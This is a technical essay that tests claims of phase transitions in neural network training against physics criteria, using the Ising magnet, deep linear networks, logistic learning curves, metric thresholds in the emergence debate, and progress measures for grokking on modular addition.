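# Order parameters for claimed phase transitions in neural network training

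## What an order parameter is and what a phase transition requires

In physics, a phase transition is a change of matter from one kind of behaviour to another, as when water boils or heated iron stops being a magnet. An order parameter is a macroscopic quantity whose value distinguishes the two phases, often by being zero in one and nonzero in the other. Neural network researchers have borrowed both terms. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights step by step until the function performs some task. Performance sometimes stays poor through most of training and then improves within a short stretch. Many papers call such an improvement a phase transition and cite as evidence a curve that bends sharply at about the same time.

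Calling a change a phase transition implies more than a steep curve. In physics, a phase transition has a definite location, sharpens in a regular way as the system grows, and looks much the same in materials with different microscopic details. A steep curve may have all of these properties or none of them, and telling which requires some physics.

### The magnet

*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) explains phase transitions with the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each atom has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way, while heat flips spins at random. The magnetization m, the average of all the spins, is the order parameter. The temperature T is the control parameter, a quantity set from outside that moves the system between phases when it changes.

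To find m, Pierre Weiss replaced the fluctuating neighbours of each spin by their average, a step that physicists call the mean-field approximation. A lone spin in a magnetic field h has the average value tanh h, where tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to 1 with slope 1 at zero. If the only field on a spin comes from its neighbours, that field is proportional to m, and the average has to reproduce itself. With T in units of the critical temperature, this gives

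m = tanh(m/T).

Zero always solves the equation. The right-hand side has slope 1/T at the origin, so above T = 1 it lies below the line m for every positive m, and zero is the only solution. Below T = 1 it starts out above the line and must cross it again, because tanh never exceeds 1. This gives two new solutions, +m and −m, which both have a lower free energy than zero. Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, and a system at fixed temperature minimizes it. As a fraction of full magnetization, the positive solution is about 0.17 at T = 0.99, 0.53 at T = 0.9 and 0.96 at T = 0.5. Just below T = 1 it follows the square root of 3(1 − T), so the curve is vertical where it leaves zero. It has no jump there, so the transition is continuous.

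The same magnet also has a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. At T = 0.5, the magnetization jumps from −0.96 to +0.96 as the external field h increases through zero. The jump shrinks as T rises and vanishes at T = 1.

Without a field, flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so up and down are equivalent. Above T = 1 the state of the magnet shares this symmetry. Below it the magnet settles into one of the two equivalent states, which is called symmetry breaking. Lev Landau made this the basis of a general theory, in which the order parameter measures how far the symmetry has broken. Close to the transition he wrote the free energy as Cm² + Dm⁴ plus a constant, with D positive. There are no odd powers because symmetry requires m and −m to have the same free energy. The free energy has a single minimum at m = 0 while C is positive, and two minima, one on either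 side of zero, once C turns negative. Neural network theorists often try to derive an expression of this form.

A finite magnet cannot have an exact phase transition. Its free energy is the logarithm of a sum with one exponential term for each arrangement of the spins. Each term varies smoothly with temperature and field, so any finite sum of them does too. A true singularity therefore requires infinitely many spins. This was not always obvious. Kadanoff retells a story about a 1937 meeting where the audience could not agree on whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, so the chairman put the question to a vote.

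Finite size rounds off the corner. If every spin couples equally to every other, the typical magnitude of m at exactly T = 1 is about 0.3 for 100 spins, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.03 for a million, whereas the equation gives m = 0. The corner appears only in the large-size limit, where the number of components goes to infinity and a steep change can become a singularity. The broken symmetry is also temporary in a finite magnet. Given enough time, a small magnet flips back and forth and its magnetization averages to zero at any temperature, which is why simulations usually record the magnitude of m. A large magnet takes so long to flip that it is effectively stuck.

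A crossover is a change between regimes that stays smooth however large the system becomes. For example, if uncoupled spins are placed in a field h, the magnetization per spin is tanh h whether there is one spin or a billion. At a single system size, a crossover can be indistinguishable from a phase transition rounded by finite size, because either can look arbitrarily steep on suitably chosen axes. Physicists distinguish them by finite-size scaling. They repeat the measurement at several sizes and examine whether and how the change sharpens, often using fluctuation measures such as the susceptibility and the Binder ratio.

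The mean-field equation does not depend on the number of spins, so it would predict the same sharp transition even for a handful of them. Kadanoff calls this a grave failure of the theory. Many theories of neural networks are also mean-field theories, and a singularity in their equations counts as a transition of the network only in a limit where the equations become accurate.

### Liquid and gas

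A phase transition does not have to break a symmetry, and boiling is an example. Its order parameter is the density, or more properly the density minus its value at the critical point. At atmospheric pressure and 100 °C, water and steam can coexist, and the water is roughly 1,600 times as dense, so density distinguishes the two states under identical conditions. No symmetry operation turns water into steam the way flipping all the spins turns an up magnet into a down one.

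Symmetry fixes the magnet's jump at zero field, but a fluid has no such symmetry to locate its jump. The equation that van der Waals proposed for fluids in 1873 allows as many as three densities at one pressure and temperature, and Maxwell had to add a thermodynamic argument to find where the jump lies. The missing symmetry also allows the boiling line to end, which it does at about 374 °C and 218 atmospheres. One can compress water, heat it past that point, lower the pressure and cool it again, and get steam without any boiling on the way. No such path could exist if a symmetry separated the two phases, because a state either has a symmetry or lacks it.

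A broken symmetry therefore supplies a natural order parameter, which is exactly zero in the symmetric phase, but a phase transition does not require a broken symmetry. Where there is no symmetry to break, only the jump in density distinguishes the phases, and away from the jump the density varies like any other quantity. This matters for neural networks because a trained network that has learned a rule may not differ in symmetry from one that has not.

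A real jump can look gradual under some choices of control parameter. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, give the example of vapour in a container whose volume shrinks. A growing fraction of the water turns liquid while the rest stays vapour, because if all the vapour condensed at once, the pressure would drop and droplets would no longer be favourable. The average density therefore changes gradually, although each droplet is much denser than the vapour around it. Averaging over a whole network could conceal a jump in its parts in the same way.

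### Networks, training and grokking

Training minimizes a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. The usual method, gradient descent, computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The test loss is the same measure computed on examples held out of training, and it shows whether the network generalizes.

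Weight decay, also known as L2 regularization, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The researcher sets its strength before training, and a larger setting pulls the weights harder towards zero.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much of a result is due to chance. Studies in the style of statistical physics often treat variation across seeds as an analogue of thermal fluctuations.

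A transformer is the type of network used in current language models. It processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information between positions in the sequence. For each position, a head computes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain.

In grokking, a network's training accuracy approaches 100 per cent early, but its accuracy on held-out test data stays poor for a long time before rising. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses the standard task of modular addition: given a and b, output the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. The network trains on only some of the p² possible pairs. With p = 5, a network could memorize that 1 + 2 gives 3, 1 + 4 gives 0 and 3 + 4 gives 2, and still have no basis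 for answering 2 + 4. A network that computes the sum would answer 1, but both networks have zero error on the three memorized pairs. Weight decay is one candidate for what keeps the weights changing during the delay, because its penalty still has a gradient after the training error has almost gone.

Zhao measures the delay by dividing the step at which test accuracy first passes some threshold by the step at which training accuracy does. Moving the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 can change the result. Grokking has become the main test case for phase-transition claims partly because the correct rule is known, so researchers can look for it inside the network instead of inferring it from accuracy.

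### Training time is not a temperature

Most published curves of grokking have training steps on the horizontal axis. In the magnet, each point on the curve of m against T describes a system that has settled at that temperature. A network at a given training step is still changing, and its state depends on where it started.

The magnet produces a similar curve when it is suddenly cooled to T = 0.5. Its magnetization stays near zero for a while, then rises to 0.96. The temperature is 0.5 throughout, so the plot against time shows the magnet approaching a single phase, even though it looks like a transition. The time of steepest rise is not a critical point, and it depends partly on how close to zero the magnetization started.

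Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) draw the same distinction in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*. They describe two ways to explore the loss landscape: following training as it moves from one flat region to another, or changing the regularization strength and seeing where the network ends up. In their account, only the second method gives phases in the static sense. Rubin and colleagues go further and treat grokking itself as an equilibrium phenomenon, driven by the amount of data, the noise or the network's width. In the experiments in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary the fraction of the table used for training and measure each network in the final, stationary stretch of its training.

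Zhao describes phase transitions during training and sketches a free energy with two minima, one memorizing and one generalizing. The memorizing minimum is lower at first, and the generalizing minimum becomes lower as training proceeds. This sketch needs an explanation of what changes the free energy, because ordinary training changes only the weights and not the loss function.

Sudden events during training can still be real and interesting. They may well be described precisely as motion between critical points of the loss, but that description differs from the one for a magnet at its critical temperature.

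### A minimizer can jump with one variable

Varying a hyperparameter and waiting for training to finish removes the problem with time but exposes another with size. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) studied how the lowest achievable loss depends on the strength of weight decay in deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices. They proved that transitions occur in networks of any size.

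A toy version with a single variable shows how. Let a chain of k weights, all equal to b, multiply an input, and let the correct product be 1. With weight decay of strength γ on each weight, the loss is

(1 − bᵏ)² + kγb².

For k = 2, the counterpart of one hidden layer, setting the derivative to zero gives b² = 1 − γ when γ is below 1 and b = 0 otherwise. As γ rises to 1, the best b shrinks continuously to zero as the square root of 1 − γ, the same law as in the mean-field magnet. This one-variable problem also has a broken symmetry, since b and −b do equally well.

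For k = 3, the global minimizer jumps as γ increases. The point b = 0 is now a local minimum at every positive γ, with a loss of exactly 1. A second minimum starts near b = 1 when γ is small, and its loss rises with γ until it reaches 1 at γ ≈ 0.397, where b is still about 0.79. Above that γ, b = 0 has the lower loss, so the global minimizer drops from about 0.79 to 0, even though neither minimum moves abruptly.

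The theorems of Ziyin and Ueda follow this pattern. Linear regression, with no hidden layer, has no transition. With one hidden layer, the transition is continuous and occurs where the weight decay equals the strength of the correlation between input and output, regardless of the number of parameters. With two or more hidden layers, the transition is first-order. Ziyin and Ueda found the same behavior in experiments with smooth tanh units, but they caution that the theory may not cover the common ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. Ladewig and colleagues extend the analysis to networks with several outputs, where lowering the weight decay produces a series of transitions. At each one, the network acquires another independent direction of the relation between inputs and outputs. The order parameters are the strengths of these directions, which are the singular values of the network's overall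 matrix. For deep networks more generally, *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) reports jumps between accuracy regimes under L2 regularization and links them to features that the network learns or unlearns.

Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, generalizes the rule that a finite system has no singularities by stating that a sharp transition requires some sort of infinity, which is usually, but not always, the size of the system. In Rubin and colleagues' primer, the probability of finding the order parameter at a value Φ behaves like exp(−d·S(Φ)), where d is a large number such as the count of particles and S is a smooth function. As d grows, all the probability collects at the lowest point of S, and the typical Φ jumps when a different minimum becomes the lowest. Ziyin and Ueda start from a probability proportional to exp(−loss/T), where T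 measures noise, and let T go to zero, so 1/T plays the role of d. With a little noise left, the weights would spend some time near each minimum, and the average b would change smoothly from its value at one to its value at the other over a range of γ that shrinks with T. In Bayesian accounts of learning, the number of training samples can play the role of d.

These results therefore need no large-size limit, and it would be a mistake to demand one. But they also establish less than the magnet example does. A jump in the minimizer of a one-variable function is common in calculus and involves no collective behaviour of many parts. The jump also concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find. Ziyin and Ueda trained a network with two hidden layers and found that, across a wide range of weight decay, it tended to reach the useful solution from initial weights of typical size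 0.3 but the trivial one from initial weights of 0.01. A jump measured in such an experiment can mark where training gets stuck, at some distance from where the two minima cross.

Papers that use the magnet analogy also disagree about what weight decay corresponds to. Ziyin and Ueda identify it with temperature, while Ladewig and colleagues compare it to an external magnetic field. Temperature is the better match in the toy example above, because the penalty treats b and −b alike, whereas a field would favour one sign and replace the continuous transition with a smooth change. Ladewig and colleagues consider a different symmetry, in which rescaling one layer and undoing the change in the next leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay does break that symmetry.

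### A looser definition

Zhao defines an order parameter as a scalar statistic that is small in one regime and large in another, near 0 for a network that memorizes and near 1 for one that has learned a structured rule. Zhao's examples include alignment with the Fourier modes that solve modular addition, the effective rank of a representation, and scores for how much a particular circuit contributes to the output.

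This definition alone is much weaker than what physics requires. The magnetization of a single spin is small in a weak field and close to 1 in a strong one, so it meets the definition even though a single spin has no phase transition. Test accuracy meets it too. The definition doesn't require a symmetry, a jump, or a limit in which the change becomes sharp.

Zhao acknowledges the gap and calls the usage operational. The definition is serviceable when read with the conditions in the surrounding text, but without them almost any curve would qualify. Under these conditions, the statistic should be connected to the mechanism that distinguishes the regimes, and it is most convincing when it isn't the metric being explained. For example, a Fourier score that changes before test accuracy does is better evidence than test accuracy alone. Experimenters should also rule out measurement artefacts and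 finite-size effects, and test whether the change becomes sharper or more stable under controlled changes of data, width, regularization or compute. Zhao regards phase-transition language as qualitative unless someone specifies both an order parameter and a scaling limit. A later chapter of the same book comes closer to the physics, with curves that are smooth at every finite scale and approach a sharp limiting curve.

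More formal definitions can be permissive too. For Ziyin and Ueda, a number b computed from the weights is an order parameter if some effective loss, a function of b and the hyperparameter alone, has the same minimum as the original loss at every setting of the hyperparameter. Read literally, this definition is satisfied by every number computed from the weights, because one can define the effective loss at b as the lowest loss among all weights that share that value of b. Their own choice, the norm of the last layer, is a good one because it is also zero in the trivial phase and nonzero in the phase where the network has learned something. They say that the norm of another layer would also work.

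### Five questions

Five questions follow for any quantity that a paper offers as evidence of a phase transition.

1. **What is the control parameter?** It should be something an experimenter can hold fixed while the network settles, such as weight decay or the fraction of data used for training. If the horizontal axis is training time, the claim concerns a trajectory.

2. **What is made large?** Candidates include the width of the network, the dimension of its input, the number of samples and the inverse of the noise. The choice is open to dispute. Rubin and colleagues scale width, input dimension and data together, while Bi and colleagues object that a change of width or depth moves between classes of model, and they enlarge the task instead. For the minimizer of a loss the answer can be that noise has gone to zero and size plays no part.

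3. **Does the quantity separate the phases by symmetry or by a jump?** A symmetry can make it exactly zero on one side. Without a symmetry there has to be a discontinuity, as with the density of water. A quantity that merely drifts from low to high does neither.

4. **Does the change sharpen with size?** One steep curve cannot answer this. It takes measurements at several sizes, or a derivation that yields the limit, and a crossover has to remain a possible outcome. Where noise is the thing taken to a limit, the corresponding test is whether the change sharpens as the noise falls.

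5. **Was the quantity fixed in advance, and do other reasonable choices agree?** A trained network offers thousands of statistics, and some of them will bend at any given moment. In a magnet the symmetry dictates the magnetization before anyone takes a measurement. In a network the researcher usually picks the statistic, often after seeing the curves, and a transition that shows up in one statistic and not in its close relatives may belong to the statistic alone.

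## How smooth training dynamics produce sudden curves

Gradient descent on a smooth loss with only two weights can produce a long plateau followed by a rapid drop. This happens without a large-system limit or any change in a control parameter, so a plateau and a drop cannot count as evidence of a phase transition.

### A product of two weights

The first example is a single weight w, fitted to a target s with the loss ½(s − w)². Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, gives dw/dt = s − w, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The error shrinks exponentially, fastest at the start, so there is no initial plateau.

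Now let the output be a product of two weights, with the loss ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab), db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight learns at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are small neither moves much. The quantities a² and b² have the same time derivative, which means that a² − b² never changes and weights that start equal stay equal. Writing u = ab for that case,

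du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation. While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s, and as u approaches s the second factor shuts the growth off. Starting from u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

The product starts at u₀, reaches half of s at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), and takes ln(81)/(2s) to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of s. For s = 1, the halfway time is about 2.3 when u₀ = 0.01 and about 6.9 when u₀ = 0.000001. The climb takes about 2.2 in both cases because its duration doesn't depend on u₀, so a smaller starting product delays the rise without changing its steepness.

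The curve therefore looks like a step only when the rise is short compared with the delay. The rise lasts 96 per cent as long as the halfway time in the first case, 32 per cent in the second, and 16 per cent if u₀ is 10⁻¹². If time is measured in units of the halfway time, the curve approaches an exact step as u₀ tends to 0, with u tending to 0 at every rescaled time before 1 and to s at every rescaled time after 1. In ordinary time, the curve shifts later without changing shape as u₀ shrinks, and learning never starts if u₀ = 0.

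This is a reason for caution about the fourth of the five questions, whether the change sharpens with size. Plotted on rescaled axes, the curves would sharpen indefinitely as the initial weights shrink, much as a magnet's transition sharpens as the magnet gets larger. A symmetry also breaks, since flipping the signs of both weights leaves the output unchanged and training settles on either the positive or the negative pair. Yet the loss is lowest at ab = s throughout training. Ziyin and Ueda showed theoretically that the same product has a static, continuous transition when weight decay is added and its strength is varied, but the logistic curve belongs to a system with no weight decay and a single phase.

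The curve shows a dynamical transition, in which the weights move from near one critical point of the loss (a point where the gradient is zero) to near another. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle, where the loss is flat to first order but decreases in some directions. Small weights start near this saddle and take a long time to leave it.

Starting with one large weight removes the plateau. With a = 1 and b = 0.01, the initial product is again 0.01, but the halfway time drops from 2.3 to about 0.6 because the large weight gives the small one a strong gradient immediately.

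### From two weights to a network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this logistic curve for deep linear networks. They broke the correlation between inputs and outputs into independent modes, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are suitably aligned, the modes do not interact, and each follows the two-weight equation.

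The network learns stronger modes first. With u₀ = 0.000001, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at time 6.9 and one of strength 0.25 at about 24.9, so the total loss falls in two stages with a flat stretch between them. The loss can flatten without the network being trapped in a local minimum. Saxe and colleagues note that in these networks every critical point other than the global minimum is a saddle.

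They compared the formula with simulations on 32 input patterns whose 1,000 output features had a tree-like structure. The formula approximated the learning curves of linear networks started from small random weights and of a network with tanh units. They caution that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

More factors make the plateau much longer. If k equal weights multiply together and each starts at 0.1, with a target of 1, gradient flow gives these times:

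| Weights in the product | Halfway time | 10–90 per cent rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.8 |

Shrinking b₀, the starting value of each weight, lengthens the delay but hardly changes the rise. The delay grows as the logarithm of 1/b₀ for two weights, but as a power of 1/b₀ for more, roughly 1/b₀ for three and 1/b₀² for four.

Alignment researchers call this explanation of S-curves multi-component learning. Some tasks need several parts of a network to work at once, and each part gets a useful gradient only to the extent that the others already work. An attention head, for example, uses two matrices to determine which positions it attends to and two to determine what it carries from them. Attending to the right place is of little use if the head copies the wrong information. As each part improves, the gradients on the others strengthen and learning accelerates.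 The explanation applies readily to the induction-head bump, a well-known feature of language models' loss curves.

A network can acquire individual skills suddenly while its total loss falls smoothly. If it learns many components at different times, their S-shaped learning curves overlap, and the total loss may have no visible plateau. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) works this out for a model in which each skill is a separate basis function. It gives formulas for both the sudden appearance of individual skills and the scaling of the total loss with training time, data and model size.

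### Thresholds in the metric

A network can also improve gradually while its score appears to jump. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and gives no partial credit. If each token is independently correct with probability p, the exact-match accuracy is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.99 lifts accuracy from 0.11 to 0.90. Each percentage point of p adds about 1.3 points of accuracy at the bottom of that range and about 9 at the top, whereas the expected number of wrong tokens falls linearly with p, from 2 to 0.1.

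This argument comes from a dispute about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict such abilities. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the researcher's choice of metric could account for the suddenness. It tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with size. The same outputs improved gradually when scored by token edit distance, which counts roughly how many tokens are wrong.

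A small test set exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.5 a model gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so on 100 questions it will usually score zero and appear to lack the ability. With more test questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that even the smallest of the four models did better than chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92 per cent of the hand-labelled cases of emergence. Multiple-choice grade gives full marks when the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise.

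The rescoring is convincing because it keeps the outputs fixed. But four model sizes are few for establishing that a curve is smooth, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. In its discussion slides on the paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), the ReFORM Reading Group adds that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities. It also points out that sharp thresholds are common in mathematics, such as the point at which a random graph first contains a group of points that are all connected to one another.

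*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not all. In some cases, runs with different random seeds split into two groups, one that has the ability and one that lacks it. A threshold in the metric is a poor explanation for a split that persists under a continuous score, but the smooth dynamics of the previous section can explain it. In the four-weight product, starting values between 0.08 and 0.12 give halfway times from about 34 to 78, while each rise takes only 1.8. If every run stops at time 50, nearly all of them will have either learned the target or made almost no progress. Two groups of seeds are therefore compatible with a phase transition but do not establish one.

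### Logarithmic axes

Papers on grokking often plot training steps on a logarithmic axis because the delay can be long. Equal distances on such an axis represent equal ratios, which alone can make a gradual change look sudden. If test accuracy starts to rise at step 95,000 and finishes at step 105,000, the rise takes 10,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 1,000,000, those steps take up less than 1 per cent of the width.

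Plotting the logistic curve on a logarithmic time axis makes its rise look like a step. With u₀ = 0.01, the curve takes 2.8 times as long to reach 90 per cent as to reach 10 per cent. With u₀ = 0.000001, the ratio is 1.4, so the rise looks steeper even though it lasts just as long.

A logarithmic time axis can even create the plateau. The single weight at the start of this section learns fastest at time zero. But plotted against log t, its curve is flat, then rises, then flattens again, because the axis stretches out the early moments, when the weight has barely changed.

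Model size is usually plotted on a logarithmic axis too, which limits how much of a curve's sharpness the choice of metric can explain. Schaeffer and colleagues use an example in which per-token loss falls as a power of model size, N^(−α). Accuracy on an L-token answer is then exp(−cL·N^(−α)), where c is a constant. Raising accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent requires the loss to fall by a factor of about 22 for any L, so a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without narrowing it. The model must become about 22 times larger if α is 1 and about 480 times larger if α is 0.5. The very steep example in the slides of the ReFORM Reading Group uses α = 10, for which a 36 per cent increase in size is enough. Exact match can hide early progress at any α, but it produces a near-step only where the loss is already falling fast with model size.

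### Word statistics in a small transformer

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) uses a linear time axis as part of its case for a transition early in training. Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds and 600 epochs (passes through the training data). At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split the text into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

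They then divided the words into windows of 21 and counted the correct ones in each. Their main order parameter is the index of dispersion D, the variance of these counts divided by their mean. A Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events, has D = 1. A value below 1 means the counts vary less than Poisson counts would, which Hong and Hong read as hidden order. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the counts match a Poisson distribution exactly.

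For correct words, D started near 1 and ended below it. For incorrect words, D started below 1 and ended near it. Both measures had cusps at epochs 230 to 250. At about the same time, the average correct word grew from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of distinct incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The training and validation losses stayed smooth.

A Poisson distribution is the wrong baseline for this experiment because it has no upper limit, while a window of 21 words can hold at most 21 correct ones. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of its neighbours, the count follows a binomial distribution with mean 21q and variance 21q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the mean gives D = 1 − q for correct words and, similarly, D = q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones.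 A model would therefore produce the reported flip just by getting more words right, even if each word's correctness stayed independent of its neighbours. The KL divergence from a Poisson distribution also grows with q for correct words and shrinks for incorrect ones, so it is not the independent confirmation that Hong and Hong take it to be.

The cusps are harder to dismiss, since a steadily rising q would not produce them. Hong and Hong interpret the temporary increase in errors as the crossing of a barrier between two minima, as in a first-order transition. But the loss corresponds to energy in that interpretation, and it did not rise with the errors. The model may instead have begun to attempt longer words before it could spell them. There are 26 one-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter ones, so the variety of errors would grow at first and then shrink as spelling improved.

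The measures also contain thresholds. Hong and Hong present them as continuous and therefore safe from the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues, but all of them start from an all-or-nothing score for each word. The reported greedy decoding adds another threshold because it always chooses the most probable character, so a slight change in two probabilities can change the output. The timing is also looser than the word "synchronized" suggests. Growth in the correct vocabulary accelerates between 250 and 400, and the paper describes the checkpoint at 300 as still approaching the transition.

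This study partly answers the fifth question, because the several statistics it tracks change at roughly the same time. It explicitly uses the training epoch as its control parameter. It uses one model size, identifies no symmetry, and leaves finite-size scaling to future work. The evidence supports a rapid improvement in spelling, which an S-curve can describe without assuming a phase transition.

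### Order parameters from the neural tangent kernel

*A Closer Look at NTK Alignment* (Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson, 2025) starts from theory instead of output statistics. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table with one entry for each pair of training examples. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at the two examples. A large entry means that a training step on one example also changes the output on the other. Under gradient flow with squared loss, the error vector r obeys dr/dt = −Kr, where K is the kernel, so the kernel determines which errors shrink first.

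Alignment measures how well the kernel suits the task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses a version of it to study grokking. The paper defines alignment as the inner product of the kernel and a matrix built from the labels, divided by the product of their norms. Alignment is 1 when the two matrices are proportional.

Castiglione and colleagues trained SIRENs, which are networks with sine-wave units, to reconstruct natural images. They derived a local approximation of the kernel and used it to connect three events that they call phase transitions: wave patterns appear in the errors, the decrease in loss slows sharply, and the kernel aligns with the image. All three quantities come from one object with a known role in training, which improves on picking a statistic after seeing the curves and partly answers the fifth question.

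However, two of the three events have counterparts in the baseline. In the two-weight model with s = 1, the loss falls at the rate 2u(1 − u)², which peaks at u = 1/3 and then drops towards zero. Any logistic learning curve therefore includes a collapse in the loss rate.

Alignment also increases in deep linear networks. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021), the final kernel of such a network, with L layers of weights started from small values, is proportional to the original input kernel plus L − 1 times a term along the target. For 100 orthonormal inputs and a target of unit length, this gives a final alignment of 0.10 for one layer, 0.20 for two and 0.45 for five. The network reaches its final alignment smoothly under gradient flow. These models have no counterpart to the wave patterns, which Castiglione and colleagues describe as a new observation.

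The three events happen during training, and Castiglione and colleagues call their perspective dynamical, so for the first question, the horizontal axis is time. A local approximation of the kernel can explain why the events are related, but it doesn't by itself provide a large-size limit or a symmetry that separates two phases.

The kernel could still be used in a static test. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) varies the learning rate and measures the kernel at the end of training. Across several architectures, larger learning rates led to higher final alignment. The learning rate is a control parameter, and repeating the measurement at several network widths would show whether any part of the curve of alignment against learning rate gets steeper as width increases.

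## Evidence from reverse-engineered networks: progress measures for grokking

Researchers have worked out the method that trained networks use for modular addition, so they can measure how much of it is present at any point in training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this for a small transformer in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) and found that the method formed gradually, over thousands of epochs in which test accuracy hardly changed.

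### Addition on a circle

The task was addition modulo 113. Given two numbers a and b, the network produces a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

The network starts by placing the numbers on a circle. Its embedding, a table with one vector for each input number, puts the number a at the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are 1/113 of a turn apart, and with k = 14 they are 14/113 of a turn apart. The vector holds the cosine and sine of the angle. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them multiply these values together to obtain the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the school identity

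cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for the sine. In effect, this rotates the point for a by the angle for b. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the rotation discards multiples of 113 automatically. The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches 1 only if c is correct.

A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely adds up the scores from five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores high at all five.

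A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by deleting frequencies. When they deleted all but the five key frequencies from the logits, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the others were mostly noise. When they deleted the five key frequencies instead, performance dropped to chance.

### Four measurements during training

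The main experiment used a transformer with one layer and trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues followed four quantities along the way:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the constant term and the waves at the five key frequencies in the logits, and measures the loss that results. It shows how well the network would do with the circular method alone.
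- **Excluded loss** deletes the key frequencies, keeps everything else, and measures the loss on the training data. It shows how well the network could still do by memory.
- **The Gini coefficient**, which economists use to measure income inequality, is applied here to the sizes of the Fourier components in the embedding and output weights. It is 0 if all the components are equal and close to 1 if a few dominate.
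- **The weight norm** is the sum of the squared weights.

These curves divide training into three periods.

| | Memorization (to epoch 1,400) | Circuit formation (to 9,400) | Cleanup (to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | roughly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

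Excluded loss rises during circuit formation because the network relies less on memory even for pairs it has memorized. The weight norm falls smoothly in this period and faster during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay drives both periods, since the circular method fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization does. On this account, test accuracy jumps when the remains of memorization stop interfering with the circular method, which the network has already learned. Runs with four other random seeds went through the same periods. Memorization ended near epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later boundaries varied.

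These curves all follow training over time, but the same study also varied two real control parameters, regularization and the fraction of pairs used for training. Without weight decay or another form of regularization, the networks did not grok, and stronger weight decay shortened the delay before generalization. With 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, the networks failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs. With 30 to 50 per cent they grokked, and with 60 per cent or more they generalized immediately. These results resemble a phase diagram, but the networks that had not generalized by epoch 40,000 might have done so with more training.

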